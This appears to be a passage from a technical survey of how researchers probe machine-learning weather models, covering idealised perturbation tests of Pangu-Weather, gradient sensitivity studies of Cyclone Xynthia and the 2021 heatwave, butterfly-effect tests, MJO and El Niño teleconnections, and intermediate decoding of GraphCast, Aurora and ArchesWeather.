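Each experiment started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any single day in the training data, and added one local disturbance. Pangu-Weather would alter this average even without a disturbance, so Hakim and Masanam subtracted the change that it would have made anyway:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f,

where N is one step of the network, x̄ is the average state, and f is an optional push applied at every step. If x = x̄ and f = 0, the right-hand side reduces to x̄. The average weather then stands still, and anything that moves comes from the disturbance.

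**Tropical heating.** This experiment steadily warmed the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C per day in northern winter. According to the classical theory of Matsuno and Gill, low-level winds should converge along the equator towards the heating, with a cyclonic gyre on each side of the equator at the western end of the heating. Rossby waves should also carry the effect into the middle latitudes, which is how El Niño affects the weather in North America.

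Pangu-Weather produced both responses. After five days, the 500 hPa height had only risen slightly over the heating and fallen to the north. A train of highs and lows then spread downstream, with anomalies above 100 m by day 20. The wave train was stronger in the northern hemisphere, where the winter jet guides such waves. Under geostrophic balance, alternating highs and lows along the jet bend it north and south. When Hakim and Masanam replaced the winter average with one that was the same at every longitude, the waves still reached North America, but their position and strength changed.

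The size of the late response is harder to interpret. The maps use contours every 2 m on day 10 and every 20 m on day 20, so the waves seem to have grown about tenfold under constant heating. A direct response to steady heating should level off, so some of the late growth may have come from jet instability, which can amplify many kinds of disturbance.

Hakim and Masanam placed a trough, an elongated area of low pressure, at 500 hPa near Japan, at the upstream end of the North Pacific jet. In theory, an extratropical cyclone should develop at the surface east of the trough. New highs and lows should also form progressively farther downstream, faster than the trough moves, because wave energy travels faster than the individual waves.

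This happened, with a surface cyclone forming east of the trough by day 2 and the disturbance along the jet reaching western North America by day 4. By then the surface cyclone lay almost directly below the trough, as in a mature storm, and the sharpest temperature contrasts were near its cold front. Smaller warm-core cyclones appeared behind it, resembling the polar lows that form when cold air crosses warmer water. With summer conditions, development was much weaker and no polar lows formed.

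The initial trough was a statistical composite of the wind, temperature and pressure that normally accompany low heights at that location. Pangu-Weather's training data included many similar troughs, so a model that only matched patterns might also have passed this test.

**Adjustment towards geostrophic balance.** The next experiment kept the 500 hPa height anomaly of the same trough and removed everything else, including its winds. Such a state hardly ever occurs outside the tropics. In theory, air should start to flow into the low and the Coriolis force should turn it to the right until, after some hours, it blows around the low. The low should weaken as the air gains energy.

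| Hours | Lowest height anomaly | Wind caused by the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 m | None |
| 1 | −89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the low |
| 3 | −74 m | Up to about 10 m/s, still inward but turning clockwise |
| 6 | −58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

The timing is plausible for 40° N. At the equator, where the Coriolis parameter is zero, the air flowed straight towards the centre of the low and turned more slowly, in opposite directions on the two sides.

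This is the most convincing of the four results because the network could not have reproduced the sequence from similar cases in its training data. Pangu-Weather normally reaches each lead time in as few steps as possible, so the three forecasts come from three different networks, each taking a single step. They show that separately trained networks produce consistent stages of adjustment, but not that any one network goes through those stages internally.

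Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather average late-summer conditions and added weak lows of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic. Real hurricanes seem to need a disturbance of at least a certain size to get started. In Pangu-Weather, lows weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. These storms moved north-west around the subtropical high, and the stronger ones took more northerly tracks, as theory predicts. When Hakim and Masanam set the humidity to zero, a strong low that had previously grown into a hurricane decayed.

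Pangu-Weather does not explicitly calculate the heat that condensation releases, so it must have learned from data that these storms depend on moisture. However, completely dry air is far outside its training data and might weaken any storm. Drying out the extratropical cyclone would be a useful control, because that storm gets much of its energy from temperature contrasts and should weaken less.

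Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model "encodes realistic physics", but they judged the results against theory and earlier studies and did not run a physical model for comparison. The agreement they found is qualitative, and later work on hurricanes shows that such agreement can miss physical errors. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes simulated storms that looked convincing but violated gradient wind balance (geostrophic balance adapted to curved flow), especially near their centres. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a version of another network, FourCastNet, without strong tropical cyclones, and it failed to forecast them, so it had not learned a relationship from weak storms that it could extend to strong ones.

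### Sensitivity to the initial state

Hakim and Masanam chose their disturbances by hand. A gradient can instead show which small changes to the starting weather would most affect a chosen part of the forecast.

Let K be one number computed from the forecast, such as the average kinetic energy of the wind over a bay, and let the forecast consist of n steps from the initial state x₀ to the final state xₙ. The chain rule gives

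∂K/∂x₀ = J₀ᵀ J₁ᵀ … Jₙ₋₁ᵀ ∂K/∂xₙ,

where the matrix Jₖ holds the rates at which the outputs of one step change with its inputs. The calculation runs from right to left, from the final weather back to the start. One backward pass gives the sensitivity to every variable at every grid point, which would otherwise take millions of separate forecasts.

This applies the saliency maps used for the small detection networks to a whole forecast. Meteorologists have long computed the same quantity with the adjoint of a physical model, as Higgs (2026) notes in comparing the two methods. To build an adjoint, they write a linear version of the model, which describes how small disturbances evolve along one forecast, and run it backwards. The linear version is difficult to write for processes such as cloud formation, and the result is usually reliable for only a few days. For a neural network, the training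 software computes the derivatives automatically.

The neural-network method doesn't need a separately written linear model, but to follow anything beyond very small changes, researchers still have to change the input, run the forecast again and compute a new gradient. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) are therefore only partly right when they say, in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, that the method is not constrained by assumptions of linearity.

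### Cyclone Xynthia

Baño-Medina and colleagues compared the two methods on Xynthia, a cyclone that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They used the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), the design behind the second version of FourCastNet. They chose K to be the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours into the forecast. An earlier study had computed the sensitivities for the same storm with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical model.

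The two sets of maps were very similar. Both showed that the wind over the bay depended most on a narrow filament of moist air inside an atmospheric river stretching from the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture in the filament and less on either side would strengthen the storm. Both also showed the same S-shaped area of sensitivity to the north–south wind. SFNO's sensitivities were coarser and had lower peaks, probably because the network smooths small-scale detail.

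When Baño-Medina and colleagues increased the lead time from 24 to 48 hours, SFNO's sensitivity to geopotential shifted west, as expected if the signal travels east with the prevailing winds. But they also found that its forecast of wind near the surface was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere. They knew of no physical reason for this and suspected that the network had learned a spurious correlation.

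They then changed the initial weather along the gradient, by about as much as the starting state is normally uncertain. After 36 hours, the kinetic energy along the storm's path had risen by 15–50 m²/s², in a storm whose forecast values exceeded 200 m²/s². Reversing the change had nearly the opposite effect. This confirms that the gradient describes how SFNO responds to changes of a realistic size. It doesn't show that the response is physically realistic, because the change was calculated from SFNO's own gradient. The evidence for realistic physics is the agreement with COAMPS.

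That agreement covers one storm, and Baño-Medina and colleagues describe the comparison as "purely qualitative". The models started from different data, used different grids and did not have the same moisture variable. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, although it made up only 0.01% of the samples.

Gradients are also hard to interpret because each one measures the effect of changing pressure or wind alone, while geostrophic balance ties the two together. The sensitivity to geopotential therefore describes the effect of an unbalanced disturbance like the one in Hakim and Masanam's third experiment, much of which would disappear within hours.

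### The 2021 heatwave, with hindsight

In June 2021 the Pacific Northwest had a heatwave well outside anything in the networks' training data. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, asked how much better GraphCast would have forecast it from a different starting state. They ran a forecast, measured its error L against what really happened, and used the gradient to adjust the start:

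xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η ∂L/∂xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the starting state after i adjustments and η sets the size of each adjustment. Repeating this many times reduced the ten-day error over the Pacific Northwest by more than 90%. The benefit disappeared after about 22 days. Pangu-Weather also made much better forecasts from the adjusted start, which suggested that the original starting state had been wrong and that the adjustments had corrected it.

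But an adjustment can improve a forecast by making the starting weather less accurate. Suppose a model moves every storm east 50 km a day too slowly. Starting a storm 250 km too far east would then put it in the right place on day 5. The same adjustment would also help any other model with that bias, and GraphCast and Pangu-Weather may share biases because they learned from the same reanalysis.

Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, ran the adjusted starting state for the heatwave through eight AI models and found that accuracy varied widely. Using 1,000-member ensembles of one of these models, NeuralGCM, they found that different starting states could lead to an accurate long-range forecast. They suggest that a starting state that gives an accurate forecast may do so by cancelling out model errors, and need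 not be closer to the real atmosphere.

In a larger study, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting weather for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. GraphCast's average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the error fell by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they repeated the procedure with higher numerical precision and a longer window. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, a correlation of 0.6 between the predicted and observed departures from normal.

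This time the improvement transferred poorly to Pangu-Weather. At four days, the adjusted starting weather reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two input times and has no vertical wind. Even so, Vonich and Hakim concluded that the adjustments corrected both errors in the starting weather and errors in GraphCast.

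The adjustments might also work like adversarial examples, small changes to an input that exploit quirks of one network. Vonich and Hakim think this unlikely, partly because their procedure reduces error and adversarial attacks usually increase it. That argument is weak because an attack can also steer a network towards a chosen output, which here was the weather that occurred. A better argument is that one starting state had to improve a long sequence of forecasts. In the longest runs, the number of adjustable inputs was only 1.6% of the number of values to be matched.

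Vonich and Hakim also point out that the average adjustment makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies suggest that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. However, adding the average adjustment to the starting weather of every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which are much harder to check against physics. The size of the adjustments also varied in a faint pattern that followed GraphCast's mesh, so they were at least partly specific to the network.

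### Very small perturbations

The tests so far used disturbances large enough to matter in an ordinary forecast, and much smaller ones should behave differently. In high-resolution physical models, a tiny error grows very quickly where there is convection, the rising of warm, moist air in storms. Within 6–12 hours, the clouds no longer match in two forecasts that started out nearly identical. The differences then spread through gravity waves and the outflow from storm clouds, and affect the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

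Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it is more than ordinary chaos, in which errors might double every day whatever their size and reducing the starting error could keep extending the forecast. With the butterfly effect, smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement in the starting data extends the forecast by less, and the length of a useful forecast has a limit.

Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six AI models, after finding in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacked the effect. They started five forecasts with each model from states that differed by only 0.1% of normal uncertainty. For comparison they ran ICON, a physical model, at grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 km. They measured how far the forecasts diverged by the variance of the wind at 300 hPa,

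DKE = var(u) + var(v),

which they call difference kinetic energy. In the finest ICON runs it grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours.

The AI models fell into two groups, and some switched groups depending on whether they ran on a GPU or a CPU.

| Test | ICON | Pangu-Weather, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPU | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
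| Fast early growth | Yes | No | Yes, often weak |
| Growth where it rains | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern unlike that of normal forecast uncertainty | Yes | No | Varies |
| Early growth at small scales | Yes | No | Partly, from noise |
| Growth mainly through air flowing apart or together | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Limit to useful forecasts | 12–13 days | None found | About 15 days for GraphCast on GPU; 17 on CPU |

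The fast growth in the last column came from numerical noise. GPUs usually run these models with fewer digits, which can cause rounding errors larger than the perturbations being tested. The noise was spread over the globe instead of concentrated in rainy areas. Running the models on a CPU eliminated it in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and reduced it to about a fifth in GraphCast. Measuring only the growth rate, or only whether a limit existed, would have made GraphCast appear to have learned physics that it had not.

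All the runs started from one date in June 2021, but they covered the whole globe and so many kinds of weather. From the second day on, the AI models' errors grew at about the same rate as ICON's. Selz and Craig found no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, which start with much larger errors.

They attribute the failure to the training data. The errors in an analysis of past weather are about a thousand times as large as the perturbations they tested, so training on such data doesn't teach a network to treat two almost identical states differently. NeuralGCM failed too, even though it solves the physical equations for large-scale flow and uses a network only for smaller processes.

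Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that coarseness is the important property of the data. They trained networks on the Lorenz 96 system, a simple set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design given every variable at every time step showed rapid error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

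Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran its 1-hour network continuously, small errors grew rapidly and spread to larger scales. That network's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, however, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz experiment because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, and each can add an error. The early error growth also did not always occur where it was raining, and the researchers do not claim it was the real butterfly effect.

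They also trained a network on ERA5 to predict past weather from the present. It had useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forecasting counterpart. Running physical equations backwards normally fails very quickly, because friction and mixing amplify small errors when reversed. The network's success suggests that it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one that includes the average effects of small-scale processes but not the processes themselves.

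Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing butterfly effect differently. Since some starting states let GraphCast follow the real weather for a month, they suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. But their procedure used the observed outcome to choose those states and may have corrected for GraphCast's errors, so a good forecast made this way does not show that the atmosphere is predictable that far ahead. Running the adjusted states in a high-resolution physical model would be a more direct test.

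### From behaviour to internal representation

At least two internal mechanisms could explain why Pangu-Weather's dry hurricane seed decayed. The network may have a feature for tropical cyclones that weakens when moisture is missing, or it may forecast the storm without such a feature, as a physical model does.

More experiments on the input may not show how a network represents the weather internally. Two networks could respond identically to every starting state and still represent the weather differently, because rotating the latent space need not change the forecast. The geostrophic adjustment test has the same limitation, since it tracks balance over hours of forecast time rather than across processor layers.

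Input experiments rule out some explanations of how a model works internally. The dry seed shows that moisture affects the predicted pressure, so the latent state must encode moisture in a form that later layers use. Some path through the network must also produce SFNO's strange sensitivity to the upper atmosphere, and tracing that path might show where the spurious correlation arises.

These experiments also give researchers a standard for judging interventions on features. If a direction in the model's activations represents moisture, removing it should make a hurricane seed decay roughly as it does in dry air.

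## Teleconnections in learned weather and climate models

When Hakim and Masanam added tropical heating in a test of Pangu-Weather, the resulting waves reached North America, but the test used average winter conditions with no other disturbances. In a real winter, tropical rain is one of many influences on North American weather, and it matters most for forecasts two weeks or more ahead, which are all poor.

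The physical link starts with heat. Where tropical rain is heavy, condensation warms the air, which rises and flows outwards about 12 km up. This outflow changes the spin of the air around it. Meteorologists measure the effect by the Rossby wave source,

S = −∇·(Vζ) = −ζ ∇·V − V·∇ζ,

where V is the outflowing part of the wind and ζ is the absolute vorticity, the air's own spin plus the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation. In the first term, air that spreads out spins more slowly, like a skater who extends her arms. In the second, the outflow carries air into regions where the spin is different. The first term almost vanishes at the equator, where ζ is near zero, and the second is large along a jet, where the spin changes sharply with latitude. Equatorial rain therefore tends to set off Rossby waves at the edge of the subtropical jet, far from the rain itself.

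El Niño lasts for months, and in northern winter its waves form the Pacific–North American pattern, with low pressure over the North Pacific, high pressure over Canada and low pressure again over the eastern United States. The Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO) changes faster, with a cycle of 30 to 60 days. It is a huge cluster of rainstorms that usually forms over the Indian Ocean and moves slowly east around the tropics. Forecasters divide the cycle into eight phases, with the rain over the Indian Ocean in phases 2 and 3 and over the western Pacific in phases 6 and 7. In *Madden–Julian Oscillation Pacific Teleconnections*, Henderson, Maloney and Son connect the MJO to monsoons, the Pacific–North American pattern and blocking (stationary highs that divert storms), and note that many physics-based models have had great difficulty simulating the MJO.

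### The MJO in two forecasting models

*Subseasonal forecasting and MJO teleconnections in machine learning weather prediction models* (Peings, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two learned models, SFNO-HENS and NeuralGCM, reproduce the MJO and its effect on the North Pacific. SFNO-HENS is a version of the SFNO network designed for very large ensembles, and NeuralGCM is partly physics-based. Their developers trained both for ordinary weather forecasting, not for forecasts several weeks ahead. The paper compares them with ECMWF's physics-based model, which is one of the best at predicting the MJO.

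Each model made 447 forecasts of about six weeks, starting on dates between October and March from 2004 to 2023. SFNO-HENS had 58 ensemble members, NeuralGCM 10 and ECMWF 11. Peings and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5.

They described the MJO by an index with two components, which together give its position and strength. The usual index includes a measure of cloud that neither learned model predicts, so they used one based on winds alone. The score is the correlation

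r = Σ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / √[Σ(a₁² + a₂²) · Σ(b₁² + b₂²)],

where a₁ and a₂ are the observed components, b₁ and b₂ are the predicted ones, and the sums run over all forecasts. Halving every predicted value leaves r unchanged, so a model can score well with an MJO that is much too weak.

SFNO-HENS kept r above 0.5, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 33 days, compared with 31 for ECMWF and NeuralGCM. Most of the test dates fall within the learned models' training periods, which end in 2015 for SFNO-HENS and 2019 for NeuralGCM. But memorised weather probably does not explain the result, because in 2020–2023, after both training periods, r stayed above 0.5 for 34 days with SFNO-HENS, 33 with ECMWF and 32 with NeuralGCM.

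Forecasts for the North Pacific and western North America were much worse. For January to March, the correlation between predicted and observed 500 hPa height was above 0.98 in week 1, about 0.5 in week 3 and about 0.2 in week 5. All three models had nearly the same scores.

A model could predict the MJO well and still get its distant effects wrong. Peings and colleagues therefore averaged the weather 5–9 days after MJO phases 2–3 and subtracted the average after phases 6–7. In ERA5, the winter difference is a wave train that starts near the jet over East Asia, with a strong high over the North Pacific that keeps storms away from the western United States.

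| Test | SFNO-HENS | NeuralGCM | ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter link, week 1 | Accurate | Accurate | Right pattern; tropical signal too weak |
| Winter link, week 3 | General pattern right; tropical signal weakened | General pattern right; tropical signal weakened | General pattern right; tropical signal about half that of the learned models |
| Winter moisture over the western US, week 3 | Dry south-west captured; north-west not dry enough | Not available | South-west not dry enough; north-west wrongly wet |
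| Autumn link, week 3 | Too weak over Alaska and North America | Too weak over Alaska and North America | Stronger, but wrong pattern |

Peings and colleagues conclude that the learned models represent the winter link better than ECMWF at week 3. They also found less drift in the learned models' Pacific jet, which should help Rossby waves follow the right path. But these results come from ensemble means, and averaging weakens any signal whose position differs between members. ECMWF's members spread out too much in the first ten days, so the MJO in its ensemble mean would fade quickly even if it stayed strong in each member.

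The week-3 test also mixes possible errors in the model's MJO with possible errors in its response to the MJO. Peings and colleagues chose the MJO dates from ERA5, so their averages include forecasts in which the model's MJO had weakened or moved to the wrong place. A weak response over the Pacific might then be the correct response to a weak MJO. Dividing the response by the strength of the MJO in each forecast would help separate the two errors.

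### Removing the tropics from a forecast

In a second experiment, Peings and colleagues chose an SFNO-HENS forecast that started on 26 December 2022, during an active MJO. The forecast had correctly predicted a persistent low off the west coast of North America, which brought three weeks of wet weather. They replaced all 74 of the input's weather variables between 25°S and 15°N with their averages for the time of year, smoothed the edges, and ran the forecast again.

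In the second week, the spatial correlation between the predicted and observed pattern fell from 0.89 to 0.18. The low disappeared, and a high formed off the coast instead. The difference between the two forecasts started in the tropics, appeared as waves in the subtropics during week 1, and reached the eastern North Pacific in week 2, which is roughly the path that theory predicts. This path is more informative than the drop in correlation, because any large change to the input might ruin a forecast.

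The experiment shows that this forecast depended on the tropics, but not whether it depended on the MJO specifically, because the replacement removed everything unusual in the tropical atmosphere, including the effects of that winter's La Niña. Peings and colleagues also picked a case where the original forecast was good. Repeating the experiment on many dates would show how general the result is, and removing only the MJO's contribution to the tropical weather would help isolate its role.

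### Correcting the tropics during a forecast

A relaxation experiment does the reverse and gives the model the observed tropical weather as the forecast runs. If the forecast for North America improves, errors in the tropics must have been limiting it. Li, Dias and colleagues, in *Relaxation experiments in ML-based weather prediction models to study subseasonal predictability*, a January 2026 preprint, applied the method to Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM. After each day of the forecast they corrected the state x by

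x̂ = x + λ(x_ref − x),

where x_ref is ERA5 at that time. Near the equator λ was 1, so ERA5 completely replaced the forecast of the corrected variables. In the narrow version of the experiment, λ fell smoothly from 1 at 5° latitude to 0 at 20°. In the wide version, it fell from 1 at 10° to 0 at 30°. The rest of the globe ran freely.

Their first case was the wet spell that Peings and colleagues studied, but with forecasts started earlier, on 15 December. Without correction, the average forecasts for weeks 3–4 from Pangu-Weather and UFS, the US physics-based model used for comparison, had almost no skill, each with a spatial correlation of 0.07 with the observed pattern. NeuralGCM did somewhat better. With the tropics corrected, all three models improved, and their ensemble members agreed more closely. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM then predicted the low over the eastern North Pacific, and the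 band of moist air moved closer to the coast.

The narrow and wide corrections gave similar results. This matters because ERA5 data as far north as 30° could have given the models direct information about the subtropical jet, which might improve a forecast without any signal from equatorial rain. The narrow correction reduces this problem but does not remove it, since it still partly corrects the air up to 20°.

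The second case, in February and March 2023, also followed MJO phases 6–7, but a high formed over the eastern North Pacific. Both learned models predicted it fairly well without corrections to the tropics, and adding them improved their typical member only slightly. The corrections improved UFS much more. Li and colleagues suggest that the learned models already had better tropical forecasts in this case, and that the tropics may have mattered less.

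They also calculated the Rossby wave source in week 2, to check whether the improvement came through the expected physical route. The abstracts of both the preprint and the peer-reviewed version, *Impacts of tropical forecast errors on two extreme precipitation events* (2026), report a consistent improvement. But in the preprint's February results, the error in the wave source fell from 0.55 to 0.38 in UFS and rose slightly in both learned models. In December it fell in all three, though much less in the learned models than in UFS.

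NeuralGCM had another advantage in these tests because it received the observed sea-surface temperature throughout the forecast. For the peer-reviewed version, Li and colleagues reran it with the sea-surface temperature fixed at its starting value and found that this advantage did not explain its lead over UFS. Still, two events from one winter are too few to show that learned models are better at such forecasts.

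### El Niño with an observed Pacific

To study El Niño's teleconnections, researchers can use a climate emulator, a learned model that simulates decades of climate. In *Extratropical Atmospheric Circulation Response to ENSO in Deep Learning Pacific Pacemaker Experiments*, Hua, Karamperidou and Meng (2025) tested DLESyM, which connects a neural-network atmosphere to a simplified ocean. When it runs freely, DLESyM produces El Niños that are too weak. Its mid-latitude weather looks realistic, but Hua and colleagues point out that it might have learned this from local statistics rather than from any connection to the tropics.

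They therefore steered the temperature of the tropical Pacific towards observations for 1900–2009 and let the rest of the model run freely. This is called a pacemaker experiment. They ran it ten times and compared the results with ten similar runs of CESM2, a physics-based climate model.

DLESyM produced the right pattern of differences between El Niño and La Niña winters, but made them too strong. In the difference field, its North Pacific low was about 50 m deeper than CESM2's, and its high over Canada and the Arctic was about 50 m higher. The differences were also stronger than in a twentieth-century reanalysis.

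The observed record contains only 21 El Niño and 18 La Niña winters, so random weather could account for some of the difference. To estimate how much, Hua and colleagues repeatedly resampled the winters and recalculated the pattern. The random variation in DLESyM was about as large as in the reanalysis, but in some regions the observed response lay outside the model's range. DLESyM does link the tropics to the middle latitudes, but its response remained too strong even when they prescribed the observed ocean temperature everywhere, so the error seems to come from the learned atmosphere.

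### Inside a network that predicts the MJO

The experiments on SFNO-HENS, NeuralGCM, Pangu-Weather and DLESyM all examined predicted or simulated weather, not internal states. Researchers have studied internal states in much smaller networks built for a single climate mode.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning the sources of MJO predictability*, trained a convolutional network to predict the Madden-Julian Oscillation (MJO) index directly from one day's weather between 20°S and 20°N. With 18 input variables, the network gave useful forecasts of the standard index up to 21 days ahead. They wanted to know whether the network relied on the MJO's large-scale shape or on the smaller storms inside it, because theories disagree about which drives the MJO.

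Most of the variation in the maps from the network's last convolutional layer was in waves longer than about 4,000 km, and the network had amplified the longest ones relative to its input. A simpler version that used one variable predicted the standard index for 15 days. When its input was filtered to leave only the large scales, it still predicted the index for 14 days. With only the small scales, it failed even on day 0, but a new network trained on the small scales alone gave useful forecasts for 8 days.

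This second network had rebuilt the large-scale pattern from the small storms. A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the input is q = A(x) cos(kx), where the cosine represents individual storms and A(x) is the slowly changing envelope that marks where they are strong. Filtering can remove every long wave from q, but squaring it gives

q² = ½A² + ½A² cos(2kx).

Smoothing removes the second term and leaves the envelope. The nonlinear activations and averaging in a convolutional network can have a similar effect, although the network does not square its input. When Yao and colleagues plotted the most influential maps in the last layer, they found a broad wave packet where the storms were active.

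The researchers identified these maps by setting one map at a time to zero and measuring the change in the output, which gives direct evidence of what the network uses. Only some of the maps mattered. Setting all the maps from the network's deeper layers to zero did not reduce skill, so those layers contributed little to the forecast.

It is less certain what the result shows about the atmosphere. The index is defined by planetary-scale patterns of cloud and wind, so any network that predicts it has to end up with large-scale information. The result also depends on the cutoff between small and large scales. When Yao and colleagues moved the east–west cutoff from 4,000 to 8,000 km and tightened the north–south limit, the small-scale version could outperform the large-scale one in networks trained for a single lead time.

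The network covers only the tropical end of the teleconnection. *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections* (2025) studied the other end, using small networks that predict winter weather patterns over Europe. In two of them, forecasts of Scandinavian blocking tended to follow MJO phase 8 by about two weeks. This relationship between inputs and outputs doesn't show how the networks represent the link.

### El Niño in twenty numbers

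Earlier attribution maps showed that a small classifier relied on the tropical Pacific to recognise El Niño. *What's in the latent space?* (Wisinski, Molina and colleagues, 2026) examined how a network stores El Niño internally. Its variational autoencoder compresses monthly maps of the tropical Pacific into 20 numbers and reconstructs the maps from those numbers. The maps show sea-surface temperature, the heat in the upper 700 m of the ocean, and outgoing longwave radiation, which indicates deep clouds. They came from a 500-year climate simulation because satellites have observed only about 14 El Niños.

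Training minimised

L = reconstruction error + β × KL,

where the KL term is a penalty that encourages the 20 numbers to vary independently. Wisinski and colleagues set β to just 0.0005, because larger values concentrated the information in a few of the numbers.

El Niño was spread across several of the 20 numbers. Three followed the standard El Niño index closely, with correlations of 0.82, −0.81 and −0.72. Another lagged the index by four months, with a correlation of 0.74, and was the most closely related to ocean heat. Some were related to whether the warming was in the central or eastern Pacific, but none separated the two types by itself.

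Wisinski and colleagues also changed the numbers to see how the reconstructed maps responded. Raising the first number warmed the eastern Pacific both at the surface and below it. Fixing it at its average changed the temperature map by about 14% of its total variation, compared with 1–4% for each of the others. Varying only this number produced nearly 70% of the variation with the others held at zero, but about 20% with them held at their averages. The researchers suggest that setting the others to zero may take the decoder away from realistic states.

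Retraining from different random weights hardly changed the reconstruction error, but a retrained network might still divide El Niño differently among its 20 numbers. The network also makes no forecasts and covers only 10°S to 10°N, so it could not represent the link to North America.

### Where a teleconnection might be found

None of these studies has located a teleconnection inside a large global forecasting network. SFNO-HENS forecasts in six-hour steps, each starting from the weather fields that the previous step produced, so a signal that takes two weeks to travel from the tropics to California takes 56 steps to get there. The network only has to move the wave a little further in each step, so it may have no feature that represents the whole link.

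The MJO network of Yao and colleagues predicts the index weeks ahead in a single pass, so everything it uses has to be present in its hidden layers at once. A global model forecasts in steps, so researchers could look for the separate parts of the teleconnection, such as the outflow above tropical rain or the Rossby wave near the Asian jet. They could then remove the outflow from the latent state at one step and see whether the wave still forms in later steps.

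## Reading a forecast at every layer of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather

GraphCast runs each six-hour step through 16 processor layers and produces weather fields only at the end. To see what the forecast would look like if the processor stopped early, Beylich and colleagues fed the latent state after each layer to the network's own decoder, which gave a complete set of weather maps each time. They call this intermediate decoding. It needs no labels for cyclones or fronts, because the decoder already turns latent vectors into pressure, wind and moisture.

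They used it on GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. ArchesWeather is a smaller transformer with 89 million weights and 32 processor layers. It forecasts 24 hours per step on a 1.5° grid, and training it took about a hundredth of the computing that either of the others needed. If the same pattern appears in all three networks, it probably doesn't depend on the details of one design.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

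The idea comes from language models. GPT-2 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by passing a vector through a stack of layers. It then multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each of 50,257 possible tokens. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to vectors from the middle of the stack and called this the logit lens. The early guesses were usually wrong but often sensible. After "model with 175", for example, the top guess in the earlier layers was "million". The guesses approached the final answer gradually, and even the earliest ones almost never looked like the input.

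The lens would fail if the layers rotated the vectors, as GraphCast's layers may do. Nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2's layers mostly don't do this because they add to the vector they receive, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens works less well on two other language models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, where its top guess was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. They gave two reasons. The same information may sit in different channels at different depths, which they call representational drift. The layers also add updates whose average is not zero, so intermediate vectors are off-centre compared with those the final matrix normally receives. To correct for this, the tuned lens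 adds a small trained correction between each layer and the output.

Weather networks need the same correction. When Beylich and colleagues decoded intermediate states directly, the maps showed traces of the mesh or attention windows, and some variables had impossibly large values, especially in the early layers.

### Training the translators

Decoding an intermediate layer directly can give the wrong forecast, as a two-channel example shows. Suppose the decoder reads channel 1 as the change in pressure and channel 2 as the change in temperature, so (−3, 2) means falling pressure and rising temperature. Layer 5 stores these same changes as (12, 3). Channel 1 holds the temperature change plus an accumulated constant of 10, and channel 2 holds the pressure change with its sign reversed. The decoder would read this as a large rise in pressure. Swapping the channels, reversing the sign of the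 pressure change and subtracting 10 from the temperature change recovers (−3, 2).

Beylich and colleagues train a translator to make this kind of correction for each layer:

X̃_F = Wᵢ X̃ᵢ + bᵢ,

where X̃ᵢ is the latent state after layer i and X̃_F is its translation into the form that the decoder expects. The matrix Wᵢ undoes the change of basis, and the constant bᵢ removes the accumulated offset. A map of this form is called affine. Each GraphCast translator has about 263,000 adjustable numbers and uses the same ones at every mesh node.

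To train the translators, Beylich and colleagues ran 1,462 six-hour GraphCast forecasts covering all of 2020, using 1,170 for training and 292 for validation. They adjusted each translator to minimise the mean squared difference between its output and GraphCast's latent state after all 16 layers in the same forecast. The training did not use ERA5 directly.

Aurora and ArchesWeather are more complicated because their processors are divided into stages, moving to a coarser grid partway through and back again later. A state from a coarse stage has to pass through two or three translators, with the network's own upsampling steps in between. Both networks also have skip connections, which carry the output of the first stage directly to the end. Beylich and colleagues kept these connections because the decoded forecasts were worse without them. A map decoded from the middle of Aurora therefore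 combines that layer's state with fine detail from a much earlier layer, whereas a GraphCast map depends on the node states of a single layer.

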